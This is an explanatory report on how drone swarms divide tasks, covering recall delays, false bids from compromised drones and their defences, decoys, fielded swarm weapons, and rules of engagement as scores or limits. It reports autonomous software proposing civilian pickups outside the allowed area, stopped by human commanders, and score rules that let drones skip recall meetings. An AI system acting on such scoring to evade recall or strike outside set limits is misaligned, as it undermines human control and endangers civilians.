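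In *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an operator sets the maximum age of the information they receive. When two robots meet, they agree on the time and place of their next meeting and work out whether one of them must visit the operator before then to stay within that limit. During each visit, the operator can ask the fleet to explore some areas first. The limit can change during the mission, for example by growing as the robots move further away. Tian and colleagues tested the system with robots in offices and caves, and note that almost all related work replaces the operator with a fixed base station.

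Sometimes an operator needs a live connection, for instance to identify an unknown object. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that normally meet in pairs, with at least one returning to the operator at a set interval. If a robot requests help, some of the others form a relay chain while the rest keep exploring. The software finds the shortest route to the robot and places each relay as far along it as the signal allows. It then assigns robots to these positions so that the last one arrives as early as possible. If there are too few robots, the operator can move closer. In a hardware test, two ground robots relayed live video from a third while the operator drove it to open a door.

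Even with regular visits, a new order may take a long time to reach every robot. Suppose six robots are arranged in a ring in which neighbours meet every five minutes, and one of them visits the operator every ten minutes. If the operator decides to recall them just after a visit, the order may not go out for ten minutes. It then takes three meetings, and up to 15 more minutes, to reach the furthest robot, so the recall could take 25 minutes in all.

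Both systems score a plan by how soon the operator has a complete map, so information that never reaches a person adds nothing to the score. They require regular contact, even when skipping it would speed up exploration. None of the planners described here scores the other benefit of contact, which is that a person can change the swarm's orders.

For recalling drones, a fixed requirement to attend meetings is probably safer than a score for making contact, because enough valuable tasks could outweigh any score. If contact is worth 10, a drone will skip the meeting to take two photographs worth 8 each. A fixed requirement would send it to the meeting anyway, and the swarm would lose the photographs even if its orders had not changed.

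## False bids, compromised drones and decoys

Relays and meetings help messages arrive but don't ensure that they are true. The bidding methods assume that every bid is honest, that each message comes from the drone it names, and that the targets on the list are real. Choi and colleagues claim that their auctions are robust to differences in situational awareness and changes in the network, but these are accidental problems, not deliberate deception.

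In the earlier auction example, drone C's true scores on the three tasks were 6, 7 and 5. Suppose C bids 99 on task 1 but doesn't go. The highest bid wins, so A and B both yield. A takes task 2 and B takes task 3, for a total of 10, and no drone does task 1. With honest bids the total was 19. If C had crashed before the bidding, A would have taken task 1 and B task 2, for a total of 14, so the false bid does more damage than losing the drone. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* makes the general point that spare robots protect a swarm against members that fail, but not against members that disrupt the others.

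Under the bundle algorithm, a compromised drone can place enormous bids on every task, leave the network and block the others permanently, as Wang, Hudack and Mou point out in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*. This works because each drone bids only where it can beat the recorded bid. In their own method, every drone starts each round with a fresh list, as if it had won every task. The drones then compare lists, and each adds at most one task. An absent drone's bids disappear at the next round, so to keep blocking the others it would have to keep transmitting, which would expose it. In 100 random trials with 20 drones and no attack, this method scored within 0.2% of the bundle algorithm.

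Clearing the bids also lets other drones take over the tasks of a drone that has crashed. But the drones must exchange lists in step, and if a working drone has only lost its link, other drones will duplicate its tasks, as they would with a short timeout.

### Where false information comes from

A false entry can reach the drones' lists from four sources, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

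| Source | In the example | Defences that help |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges messages | A transmitter on the ground announces that C bids 99 | Authentication |
| A captured or faulty member | C itself announces 99 | Plausibility checks, reputation, fault-tolerant agreement, shared ledgers |
| A member with honest but wrong sensing | C misjudges its position and bids 11 | Plausibility checks, comparison with other drones' readings |
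| A decoy | Task 1 is a dummy, and every drone scores it as real | A different kind of sensor, or a person |

### Forged messages

Digital signatures stop most forgeries. Each drone signs its messages with a secret key, and the others use the matching public key to check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists missing authentication among the security gaps researchers have found in multi-robot task allocation.

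Each drone has to sign its own bids, because other drones pass them on. If drone B relays drone C's bids to drone A and signs only the message it sends, a captured B can report a bid of 99 that C never made. If each bid includes C's own signature, B can't invent or change one. B can still withhold a bid, and A can't tell that from a bad link.

Signatures also don't limit how many identities one machine can have. In a Sybil attack, a single radio transmits under the identities of dozens of drones. An operator can prevent this by loading a fixed list of permitted keys before launch. Swarms open to other people's robots need another way to control access, which is the subject of *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026).

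Signatures do not stop false bids from a drone that the enemy controls or whose software is faulty, because the drone can still sign them with a valid key.

### Checking whether a bid is plausible

If no task is worth more than 12, the other drones can reject a bid of 99. But C can beat A by bidding only 10.5, and a simple limit catches only bids above 12.

A stricter check compares the bid with the bidder's position. Under the earlier scoring rule, where a site worth 100 loses 10% of its value every minute, a drone 3 km (three minutes) away can't honestly bid more than 72.9. Neighbours that know its position can reject any higher bid. This weakens the auction's main advantage, that drones didn't need to know each other's positions.

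A faulty drone could then report a false position to match its bid. A drone 3 km from the site has to shift its reported position by only a little over 400 m to beat an honest rival at 2.6 km. Neighbours can estimate its real distance from the strength of its radio signal, and *Enhancing the resilience of UAV networks against GPS spoofing* combines such estimates with reputation scores. The estimates are rough. If received power falls to an eighth when the distance doubles, a random halving of the power makes a drone 1 km away seem 260 m further off.

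Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a taxi fleet using records of real demand in San Francisco and real data on falsified GPS signals. The compromised vehicles reported false positions, attracted requests and never picked anyone up. Because the false positions were close to the true ones, they were hard to detect from position data alone, yet they could still destabilize the service. They could also make a planner that simulates future steps perform worse than the simpler method it was meant to improve, because its simulations assumed that the compromised vehicles would pick up passengers.

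The researchers added evidence of behaviour, such as completed pickups, expired requests and how often requests changed hands. Software on a central server then classed each vehicle as cooperative, suspect or adversarial and left the adversarial ones out of later plans, which could make the service stable again. But in a decentralized swarm with broken links, each drone would see different evidence and might exclude different members.

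Checks also wrongly flag honest drones. Suppose a check catches 95% of compromised drones and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In a swarm of 40 with one compromised member, it will flag about two honest drones for each compromised one it catches. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (2023) prioritizes finding as many malicious drones as possible, and reports that one of its algorithms is more likely to misclassify honest drones when there are few malicious ones, which is the situation a designer would normally expect. If an excluded drone continues its tasks, other drones will also duplicate its work.

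### Reputation

A drone that bids honestly and then doesn't go passes every check on its bid, and only its record gives it away. A common way to score a record is

$$R = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2} ,$$

where $s$ is the number of tasks a drone has done as promised and $f$ the number it has failed. A drone with eight successes and no failures scores 0.9. If the others exclude it when it falls below 0.5, it can fail eight tasks and still be in the swarm. Giving recent events more weight would catch it sooner, but it would also expel honest drones that met a headwind.

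The swarm also needs a way to confirm that a task was done. If it relies on each drone to report its own results, a captured drone can falsely report that it has finished. CC-OPI's lists of finished tasks are permanent, so one false report would keep other drones from taking on the task for the rest of the mission. A second drone could check, but that would take another flight.

In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), robots build a shared blocklist from their accusations against each other, but a captured drone can also accuse honest ones. A hostile drone excluded from the network can still block paths or cause collisions. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes RoboRebound, a system designed for this problem.

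### What model checking found

Model checking can find failures that tests miss, because software searches every sequence of events up to a chosen size for one that breaks a rule. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) applies this method to the family of auctions that includes the bundle algorithm. Alloy is a language for describing such systems, and its analyser turns the question of whether the bidders always agree into a large logic problem. With three bidders and two items, the first version of this problem had about 259,000 logical clauses. A more compact version had 190,000 and cut the running time from about a day to under two hours.

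The bidders always agreed except when bids could rise as a bidder won more items and a bidder that lost an item also had to release everything it had added later. Suppose drone 1 bids 10 on site X and then 30 on site Y, which is worth more to it once it has X. Drone 2 bids 10 on Y and then 20 on X. When they compare lists, each has lost its first site, so each must also release its second. Both lists are now empty, so the drones repeat the same bids forever. This happens without either drone being faulty, because the designer's bidding rule breaks the condition of diminishing marginal gain.

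Mirzaei and Esposito let bidders bid again on items they had already lost, and found cases in which the bidding never settled. A captured drone could therefore keep a swarm negotiating without inflating any bids. Mirzaei and Esposito suggest that bidders sign their messages and remember their neighbours' past bids, so they can ignore forbidden repeats, but leave a full defence to later research. Forbidden repeats would be hard to identify in flight, because an honest drone that has moved closer to a task has good reason to bid on it again.

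Any failure found with three bidders is real, but finding none doesn't prove that a swarm of 50 would have none. The model also didn't cover inflated bids like C's 99.

### Agreement despite faulty members

A faulty drone can also send different messages to different drones. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) calls robots "Byzantine" if they behave inconsistently or against their design, whatever the cause. The name comes from Lamport and colleagues' Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

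Three drones can't solve it if one is faulty and messages have no signatures. Suppose A tells the others whether it will take task 1. B hears "yes", but C reports that A told it "no". Either A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which. A fourth drone, D, settles the matter. If C is misreporting, B and D both heard "yes" and outvote it. If A sent conflicting messages, B, C and D compare what they heard, end up with the same three reports and reach the same majority. In general, $n$ drones can agree despite $f$ faulty ones only if

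$$n > 3f .$$

Signatures relax this limit, because C can't alter a message that A has signed, and two contradictory messages signed by A prove that A is faulty. But signatures help only if messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be late by any amount, as under jamming, the limit still applies.

A partition makes the limit hard to meet. Ten drones can tolerate three faulty ones. If they split into two groups of five, each group can tolerate only one, but one group will have at least two of the three faulty drones. The drones can't determine which group is safe because they have no information about how the faulty members are distributed.

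Protocols for ten drones, of which up to three may be compromised, typically require seven matching votes. Any two sets of seven share at least four drones, including at least one honest one, so two contradictory decisions can't both pass. If the swarm splits into two groups of five, neither can collect seven votes. Each group must either stop assigning tasks, which leaves them undone, or lower the threshold and risk a decision that conflicts with the other group's.

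Even successful agreement guarantees only that the honest drones have the same record of what C sent. If C sends 99 to everyone, they will all agree on 99.

Planners can instead avoid relying on any single drone. *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments* (2020) studies how to find assignments that still work when some agents fail completely, either at random or because an adversary chooses them. If two drones are sent to a task and one has been captured and doesn't go, the other can still do it, provided the planner doesn't let the captured drone's bids decide where the others go. In an attack, the second drone adds the same danger to bystanders as an accidental duplicate would.

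### Shared ledgers

A blockchain is a shared record that every robot copies. Robots sign their entries and group them into blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The best-tested use of blockchains in swarms is measurement, not dividing up tasks.

Strobel and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 robots estimating what share of a floor was white. The true figure was 75%, and up to seven faulty robots always reported zero. When the robots averaged their estimates, a single faulty robot increased the other robots' error by more than 10 percentage points. Discarding the two highest and two lowest values worked with up to three faulty robots. Both methods failed when one robot took on a new identity every second.

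With the ledger, a robot had to pay a deposit of 40 tokens for each report, and it lost the deposit if the report was more than 20 points from the current estimate. New identities were useless because they had no tokens. The results were better, but when the robots had to decide for themselves that they had agreed, the average error with seven faulty robots was still about 20 points.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, repeated the idea with 24 real robots on a floor that was 25% white. With nine robots always reporting zero, the median error stayed below 2.2 points. Robots whose reports were accepted got their tokens back plus a share of those lost by robots whose reports were rejected. If three of 16 reports were rejected, the other 13 robots each gained about nine tokens. Faulty robots soon had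 too few tokens to report. In one long simulation, two honest robots also earned much less than the rest because their first readings were inaccurate.

The nine faulty robots made up more than a third of the 24, but they only sent false readings and didn't attack the ledger itself. Their readings were also easy to detect. With the same 20-point tolerance, a robot reporting 6% would have passed the check and earned rewards, and nine such robots would have pulled the estimate down to about 18%. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter robots could get around their rules, and that no ledger of this type is trustworthy once an attacker controls more than half of the robots.

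The method doesn't carry over directly to bidding. All the robots were measuring the same floor, so an unusual reading was suspicious, but bids are supposed to differ, and the bid from the drone best placed for a task should stand out. A ledger could take a deposit from the winner of each task and return it on completion, but the swarm would again need a trustworthy way to confirm that the task was done. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) observe that ledger research had produced proofs of concept tailored to particular tasks. They propose a more general framework, but it is also for agreeing on observations.

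Time is another obstacle. The real robots took at least 15 seconds to add each block, and a drone at 25 m/s flies 375 m in that time. The 2023 paper suggests leaving urgent decisions to the individual robots. A partition can also produce two versions of the ledger. When the groups met, the 2020 system kept the longer version, and entries found only in the shorter one had to wait for confirmation again. That could cancel a task assignment on which a drone had already acted.

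### Decoys

A decoy can mislead a swarm even when all the bids are honest and all the drones' lists match. In the earlier photography example, three drones shared a site worth 10 and a site worth 3, and the best plan collected an expected 9. Suppose someone adds a dummy that looks like another site worth 10. One drone now goes to the real big site, one to the dummy, and the third to either, since a second visit to either seems to add 2.5 and a visit to the small site only 1.5. The swarm collects an expected 7.5 if the third drone goes to the real site and 5 if it goes to the dummy.

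Voting among drones can make misidentification more likely. If three drones each have a 10% chance of misidentifying an object, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if a decoy fools each drone 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time. Drones with the same camera and recognition software also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten matching reports may be little more reliable than one.

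*Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) shows that assuming independent errors can fail badly. In simulation, false reports from malicious drones misled about 60% of the honest ones. The accuracy of a standard method that treats errors as independent fell towards zero, while the paper's own method stayed nearly perfect. Some honest drones in that swarm still had correct readings, but a good decoy may leave no drone with a correct reading.

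A second sensor helps if it measures something the decoy doesn't imitate. Suppose a dummy vehicle fools the camera 90% of the time and a heat sensor 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, it fools both 18% of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree also rejects some real targets, such as a vehicle whose engine has cooled. Sending a person the same camera picture is a weaker check than it seems, because the same features may fool the person.

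### When the swarm attacks on false information

A false bid usually prevents an attack, so it mostly hurts the attacking side. But if the swarm is defending a town and a false bid leaves an incoming missile with no drone to intercept it, the residents suffer.

False target reports and decoys are more dangerous for civilians because they cause attacks. A commander may accept some risk to people in nearby houses to destroy a missile launcher. If the launcher is a dummy, those people face the same risk for almost no military gain. A captured drone that reports a bus as a military truck could do more harm if the other drones assign one of their number to attack the bus without checking it themselves.

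Designers can limit the harm from false messages by letting a message from another drone call off an attack but not start one on its own. The attacking drone, or a person, would have to confirm the target independently. But one captured drone could then stop the whole swarm from attacking, so this rule, like the one against taking over a silent drone's target, suits attacks near civilians better than the defence of a ship.

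False information also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The signature on a false report shows which drone's key signed it, but not whether an enemy, a software fault or a dirty lens caused the error. Even if an enemy caused it, people on the swarm's own side chose which defences to include and whether one drone's report was enough to start an attack. A commander who knew that the recognition software confused dummies with real vehicles, and still let the swarm attack on camera evidence alone, is partly to blame if a decoy deceives it.

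## What tested and fielded swarm weapons do

Most evidence so far comes from simulations and research flights with a few drones. Weapons that armies have used or tested divide targets in simpler ways. Some follow a fixed order of attack. In others, a person picks the target, and the software mainly flies the drones there and keeps them out of each other's way.

| System | Who or what chose the targets | How the weapons divided them | Link between them | Status |
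|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone (Britain) | A priority order | By place in the salvo | Probably none needed | In service for over 20 years |
| V2U (Russia) | Probably onboard software | By wing colour, in one account | Cameras | Used in combat |
| Israeli drones in Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Used in combat |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Operator | On the operator's instruction | Radio | Used in combat |
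| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Operator, with a scout drone | Bombers attack what the scout found | Unclear | Reported combat use |
| Nemyx (Auterion, US) | Operator | By priority, or one aim point each | Radio | Live-fire test |
| CODE (US) | Commander's objectives, plus targets found in flight | Among the aircraft, by an unpublished method | Reduced radio | Flight tests, virtual targets |
| Green Wolf (US) | No attack | Nothing to divide | Data network | Test without weapons |
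| ALMA (Sweden) | Onboard software, within human limits | Only one drone | None needed | Test with an explosive |

### Fixed orders of attack

Crews can fire Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, in salvoes. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next highest, and so on, according to The Straits Times. If every missile stores its place in the firing order and ranks the targets identically, the missiles can divide the targets without exchanging messages, so jamming can't disrupt the assignment.

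This is shared calculation reduced to a single rule, and it would fail in the same way if the missiles had different information. Suppose each missile ranks the vehicles it can see, and there are three, A, B and C, in order of priority. The second missile can't see A, so it ranks B first and C second, and attacks C. The third missile sees all three and also attacks C, so B escapes. The Straits Times doesn't explain whether the missiles rank targets themselves or who sets the priorities.

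The Russian V2U, a small attack drone, reportedly adds a way to correct the order in flight. Each drone's wings are a different colour, which marks its place in the order. A red drone might take the top target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may wrongly move up, and the drones behind it then move up too.

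Suppose seven drones fly towards seven ranked targets. The third loses sight of the second, assumes it has gone and moves up to target 2. The fourth is watching the third, so it moves up to target 3, and the rest follow. Two drones now attack target 2 and none attacks target 7. One lost view changed the targets of five drones, whereas the broken link in the auction affected only the two drones that wanted the same task. A second break further back would leave target 6 uncovered as well, though these are at least the lowest-ranked targets.

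A fixed order also doesn't account for which drone is nearest. This makes little difference here, because drones with the same warhead flying close together would make almost identical bids.

The evidence for the V2U's behaviour is uneven. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published details from captured drones in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the drone may be able to swarm. CSIS, a Washington research institute, concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. It reports that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, which scatter when air defences hit one of them and then regroup. But it describes the idea that the drones recognise each other by their wing markings as an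 inference, and it doesn't say that the colours of the markings set priorities. The queue, and the error that comes with it, therefore rest on The Straits Times' account.

It is also uncertain who chose the targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays a report by Serhii Flash, who posts about the drones on Telegram. He wrote that seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025 and then reportedly dived at cars and people in its market. CSIS cites what is probably the same attack as evidence that the drones chose their own targets. But V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems for the mobile phone network. The HUR said that an operator could use this link to fly the drone by hand, so a person may have picked the market.

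That explanation is much weaker for the later drones. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other outside link. Nobody could have steered them or called them back after launch. Their onboard computer ran a neural network that detects objects in camera images, but what Russia trained it to attack is unknown. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy to recognise, but doubts that software could pick out the civilian cars that both armies use near the front unless the camera showed uniformed soldiers getting in.

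### One operator with several drones

The Israel Defense Forces used the first drone swarm in combat in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, according to The Straits Times. How the drones communicated is unclear. They may have divided the search among themselves, as Bates and Quick's definition of a swarm requires, or their operators may have divided it for them.

In Ukraine, the best-described systems leave the choice of target to a person. Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, flies small quadcopters to an area set in advance, where they circle in radio contact with one another. The operator identifies targets and tells the drones to strike. The software handles navigation, so the operator can gather several drones before an attack instead of flying them in one at a time. A Ukrainian operator who uses Pasika, call sign Samosud, says this has been highly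 effective against massed Russian assaults. His opinion carries more weight than the maker's because he doesn't sell the system, but he gives no figures.

Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. With one target and two bombers, there is almost nothing to divide. By its own account, Swarmer has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, where the division of targets would matter much more.

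Auterion, an American company, sells the computers and software that let other makers' drones fly and strike autonomously. According to the company's head, Lorenz Meier, its swarm program, Nemyx, lets drones communicate so that they attack targets in order of priority and take over the target of any drone that is lost. In January 2026 one operator used three drones to destroy three targets at a military range in Florida. Defense and Munitions reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorized the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance and kept the drones out of each other's way.

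Auterion (2026) called this a global first. Swarmer's reported success came four months earlier, in combat, so the claim holds only if you count just attacks on several targets at once. The targets in Florida were inflatable tanks, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article. That article also describes a demonstration its reporter watched at a Maryland farm in August 2026.

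Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives flew in a V towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture on a handheld screen and marked five patches of the tank. He then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone locked onto its own patch, ready to follow if the tank moved, and the five flew the last 200 m by themselves and hit the tank one after another.

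A person had made nearly every important decision in that attack, down to which patches of the tank the drones should hit. The software still had to match drones to patches, but any of the 120 possible matchings would have put one drone on each patch. Once the drones had locked on, they didn't need messages to keep to the plan, so losing the link between them would probably have made no difference.

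Meier says drones with Auterion's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with software that helps recognise the target. Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg they couldn't comment. Bloomberg also reports that these drones operate autonomously in Ukraine, but one at a time. The Straits Times had suggested earlier in the year that Nemyx might already be in use there. Resilience Media quotes Meier as saying Auterion has demonstrated swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps, while InternetUA mentions two swarms of 11 operating together. Those may be the same event. Allocating targets is easier for two groups of 11 than for one group of 22 if a person has already divided the targets between the two groups.

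### A mistake in a Pentagon trial

Auterion is one of 27 companies that the Pentagon selected for Swarm Forge, a competition to develop autonomous drone swarms. In these trials the drones may find a target and attack it autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice.

In June 2026 the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of them, from companies that the Pentagon hasn't named, proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area, and the commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the software had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota Hilux trucks in a desert.

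Two safeguards failed before a person stepped in. The recognition software mistook the pickups for military vehicles, and nothing removed them from the list for being outside the area. Software could check the area without identifying the vehicles, by comparing each target's position with the boundary before any drone proposes it. An error in the estimated position could still let through a pickup near the edge.

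This account is among the most useful evidence about these systems because it describes a failure. But it comes from an anonymous official and doesn't include the total number of targets the drones proposed, so nobody outside the programme can work out an error rate.

### Aircraft that shared out objectives

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closer to the research algorithms. It aimed to have drones find and attack targets under established rules of engagement, with one human mission commander supervising (Hoffman 2018, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*).

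DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A commander gave the aircraft objectives, which they allocated among themselves. They went after both planned targets and new ones that appeared during the mission, against simulated air defences. They had no satellite navigation for long periods, and they continued without live human direction when communications failed.

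In the final demonstration of CODE, in February 2019, six real aircraft flew four runs alongside as many as 14 virtual ones. According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact with its operator had previously gone back to its last programmed mission, but a team using CODE could keep sharing information and respond to new threats.

The testers simulated the targets and the weapons' effects. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those planned for CODE. The testers scaled the threats to match, but radio delays don't scale with aircraft speed. If the team needs two seconds to settle an assignment, a drone at 25 m/s covers 50 m in that time and one at 250 m/s covers 500 m, so coordination was probably easier in the tests than it would be at full speed.

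DARPA also doesn't distinguish clearly between the link to the commander and the links between aircraft. It says the aircraft shared information with minimal communication, so some messages presumably got through. A test with the aircraft cut off from each other would have been much harder. Neither announcement names the allocation method. An Air Force adviser called the concept "play-based tactics", which suggests that the aircraft followed prepared team manoeuvres, like plays in American football. A play can assign roles by a fixed rule, a calculation or an auction, so the term doesn't show whether CODE used bids.

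DARPA handed its CODE software to the US Navy's aviation command in 2019. CODE's manager said then that procedures required at least one operator for each drone. Breaking Defense (January 2026) still described the normal model as at least one trained operator directing each drone by remote control for all but the most basic tasks.

From 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted swarms in which an operator designates the targets and the software allocates the tasks. Its planned Grom aircraft would lead up to ten small drones that exchange data continuously, reassign tasks and replace a lost leader. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded this, and the Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed couldn't confirm any use. Because Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in Ukraine, CSIS takes the lack of evidence as a strong sign that the swarm never got past the concept stage.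 That inference is reasonable, but weaker than one based on recovered wreckage.

### Green Wolf and ALMA

Two recent tests automated other parts of an engagement. In one, the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI flew a group of Green Wolf drones carrying electronic warfare equipment. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the drones detected an unknown source of radio emissions, classified it and shared the data. Shield AI's software then marked dangerous zones and sent later aircraft around them without an operator's command. The drones released no weapon, and the test took place under controlled conditions.

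The drones were sharing information, not dividing up targets. Errors in such a system tend to be less serious, since a false alarm sends later aircraft on a detour. An allocation algorithm could still use a shared map like this, because the longer route around a danger zone would lower a drone's bid for the tasks beyond it.

The other was the Swedish trial of January 2026, in which a single drone chose an armoured engineering vehicle and struck it. The drone, ALMA, is a cheap attack model from BAE Systems Bofors that runs Scaleout's recognition software. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that it completed the mission in under 320 seconds, including about 200 seconds of reconnaissance. People set the mission's parameters, someone pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take over, although the article's headline says that the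 drones require no human input. The pilot could have intervened only over a working link, so a test under real jamming would lack that safeguard.

Only one drone flew, so the test doesn't show how drones would divide targets. If three flew with the same priorities and no link, all three would probably choose the engineering vehicle, as the three cut-off drones in the photography example all went to the big site. To choose different targets, they would need a rule like Brimstone's or a way to exchange messages. The account of the strike draws on Scaleout's own video, and no NATO order or combat use had followed when Tom's Hardware reported the strike.

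Scaleout also showed the Swedish Air Force how its software handles a restored link. The company disconnected a computer from its network, and the computer kept detecting objects and storing the results. When reconnected, it sent its backlog in a set order, starting with a signal that it was working, followed by urgent alerts. In a swarm, target claims and completion reports would belong near the front of that queue, because contact between drones can last only seconds.

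### One person in charge of a mixed group

The Pentagon now wants software that can direct drones, boats and ground vehicles from different makers. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for adopting commercial technology, launched a prize competition worth up to $100 million for such software, called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) says the software should turn a commander's speech, text or touch input into instructions for the machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped to launch the competition, wanted people to specify effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He described the human as the ethical decision maker, who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

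On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the statement, in which a Navy SEAL involved in the programme says the software puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the competition eliminates companies round by round and includes live testing. The department will publish the results when the competition ends.

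The statement gives no details of how the software divides tasks. A single layer that takes one person's orders and passes them to a mixed fleet sounds more like central planning than an auction. If so, it would depend on the link to the operator's station, unless the vehicles can also reassign tasks among themselves. The statement also includes no claim that one person can safely supervise such a group, which trials with operators would have to test.

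### How far bidding has left simulation

None of these accounts describes drones exchanging bids for targets in combat. Among systems now on sale, Nemyx comes closest because it replaces a lost drone, but a priority list and a rule for which drone goes next can do that without bids. Outside simulation, bidding has been used mainly in research flights such as MIT's, where three drones bid for observation and relay tasks. CODE flew six real aircraft, but its method is unpublished. HG-STR, the learned policy, has not yet flown.

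An army that used auctions would have good reason to keep them secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that no army uses them. Still, most of the systems in use wouldn't gain much from them. Bidding helps when scattered drones with different equipment have many tasks to divide. Swarmer's two bombers have one target, and V2Us fly in a group and all carry the same warhead. Bidding also needs radio, and some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the networks that carry their data are hard to scale up.

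The size of an attack alone is poor evidence that the drones coordinated with one another. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. But hundreds of pilots, each flying one drone on a shared schedule, could produce the same attack.

Successful demonstrations are little evidence of reliability either. If each of three drones had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would still succeed in one attempt out of eight, and a company can choose which attempt to publish. Military observers at the Florida test and a Bloomberg reporter at the Maryland one confirm that both events happened, but Auterion staged them and the observers saw no series of trials. No independent group has published repeated tests of any of these systems under jamming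 that count the duplicate and orphaned targets.

The Orchestrator results could be the first large set of such figures if the Pentagon includes the failures. A list of winners and completed missions would leave out cases where a drone proposed a pickup outside the boundary and a person stopped it.

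## Turning priorities and rules of engagement into scores and limits

In the Pentagon trial, people had set the operating area beforehand, but the software still proposed pickup trucks parked outside it as targets. A commander can direct a swarm by setting limits, such as a boundary, or by writing preferences into the score function that the drones use to compare tasks. A drone will sacrifice any preference in the score function if it gains enough on others, but it can't cross a limit that the software enforces.

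### From an order to numbers

Suppose a commander tells a swarm to photograph a bridge first and then two depots, to finish by noon and to stay south of a river. Software might represent the order like this:

| Part of the order | Representation | Can a large enough gain outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge matters more than the depots | Values, such as 100 for the bridge and 40 for each depot | Yes |
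| Sooner is better | A discount, such as 10% of the remaining value every minute | Yes |
| Save fuel where possible | A weight on the distance flown | Yes |
| Finish by noon | A time window, outside which no drone may start the task | No |
| Stay south of the river | A boundary | No |
| Use only drones with cameras | A table of which drone may do which task | No |

Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may use weapons. Most are limits, like those in the last three rows.

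The commander ranked the sites, but the formula needs exact ratios between their values, and these can reverse the ranking. A drone bids 34.9 for the bridge ten minutes away and 36 for a depot one minute away, so it claims the depot first. With these numbers, a depot beats the bridge whenever it is more than about 8.7 minutes closer, a trade-off the commander never chose. Using a single discount rate also ignores differences in urgency, because a bridge will still be there in an hour and a convoy may not.

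Values also add up. If there were a third depot, the three would be worth 120 together, and a planner that maximizes the total would skip the bridge if the swarm had time only for the bridge or for all three depots. To make the bridge an absolute priority, the designer has to value it above all the lesser tasks combined, or have the software assign it before any other task.

### Penalties and prohibitions

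Suppose target X is worth 100, but the score function deducts 60 because civilians are nearby. Target Y is worth 30 and has nobody near it. X scores 40 and Y scores 30, so a drone that can attack only one attacks X. The table shows what happens with other penalties.

| Rule for X | Y available | Another drone has taken Y | Y available, X's value raised to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 | Attacks X | Attacks X | Attacks X |
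| Penalty of 80 | Attacks Y | Attacks X | Attacks X |
| Penalty of 120 | Attacks Y | No attack | Attacks X |
| Prohibition | Attacks Y | No attack | Attacks Y |

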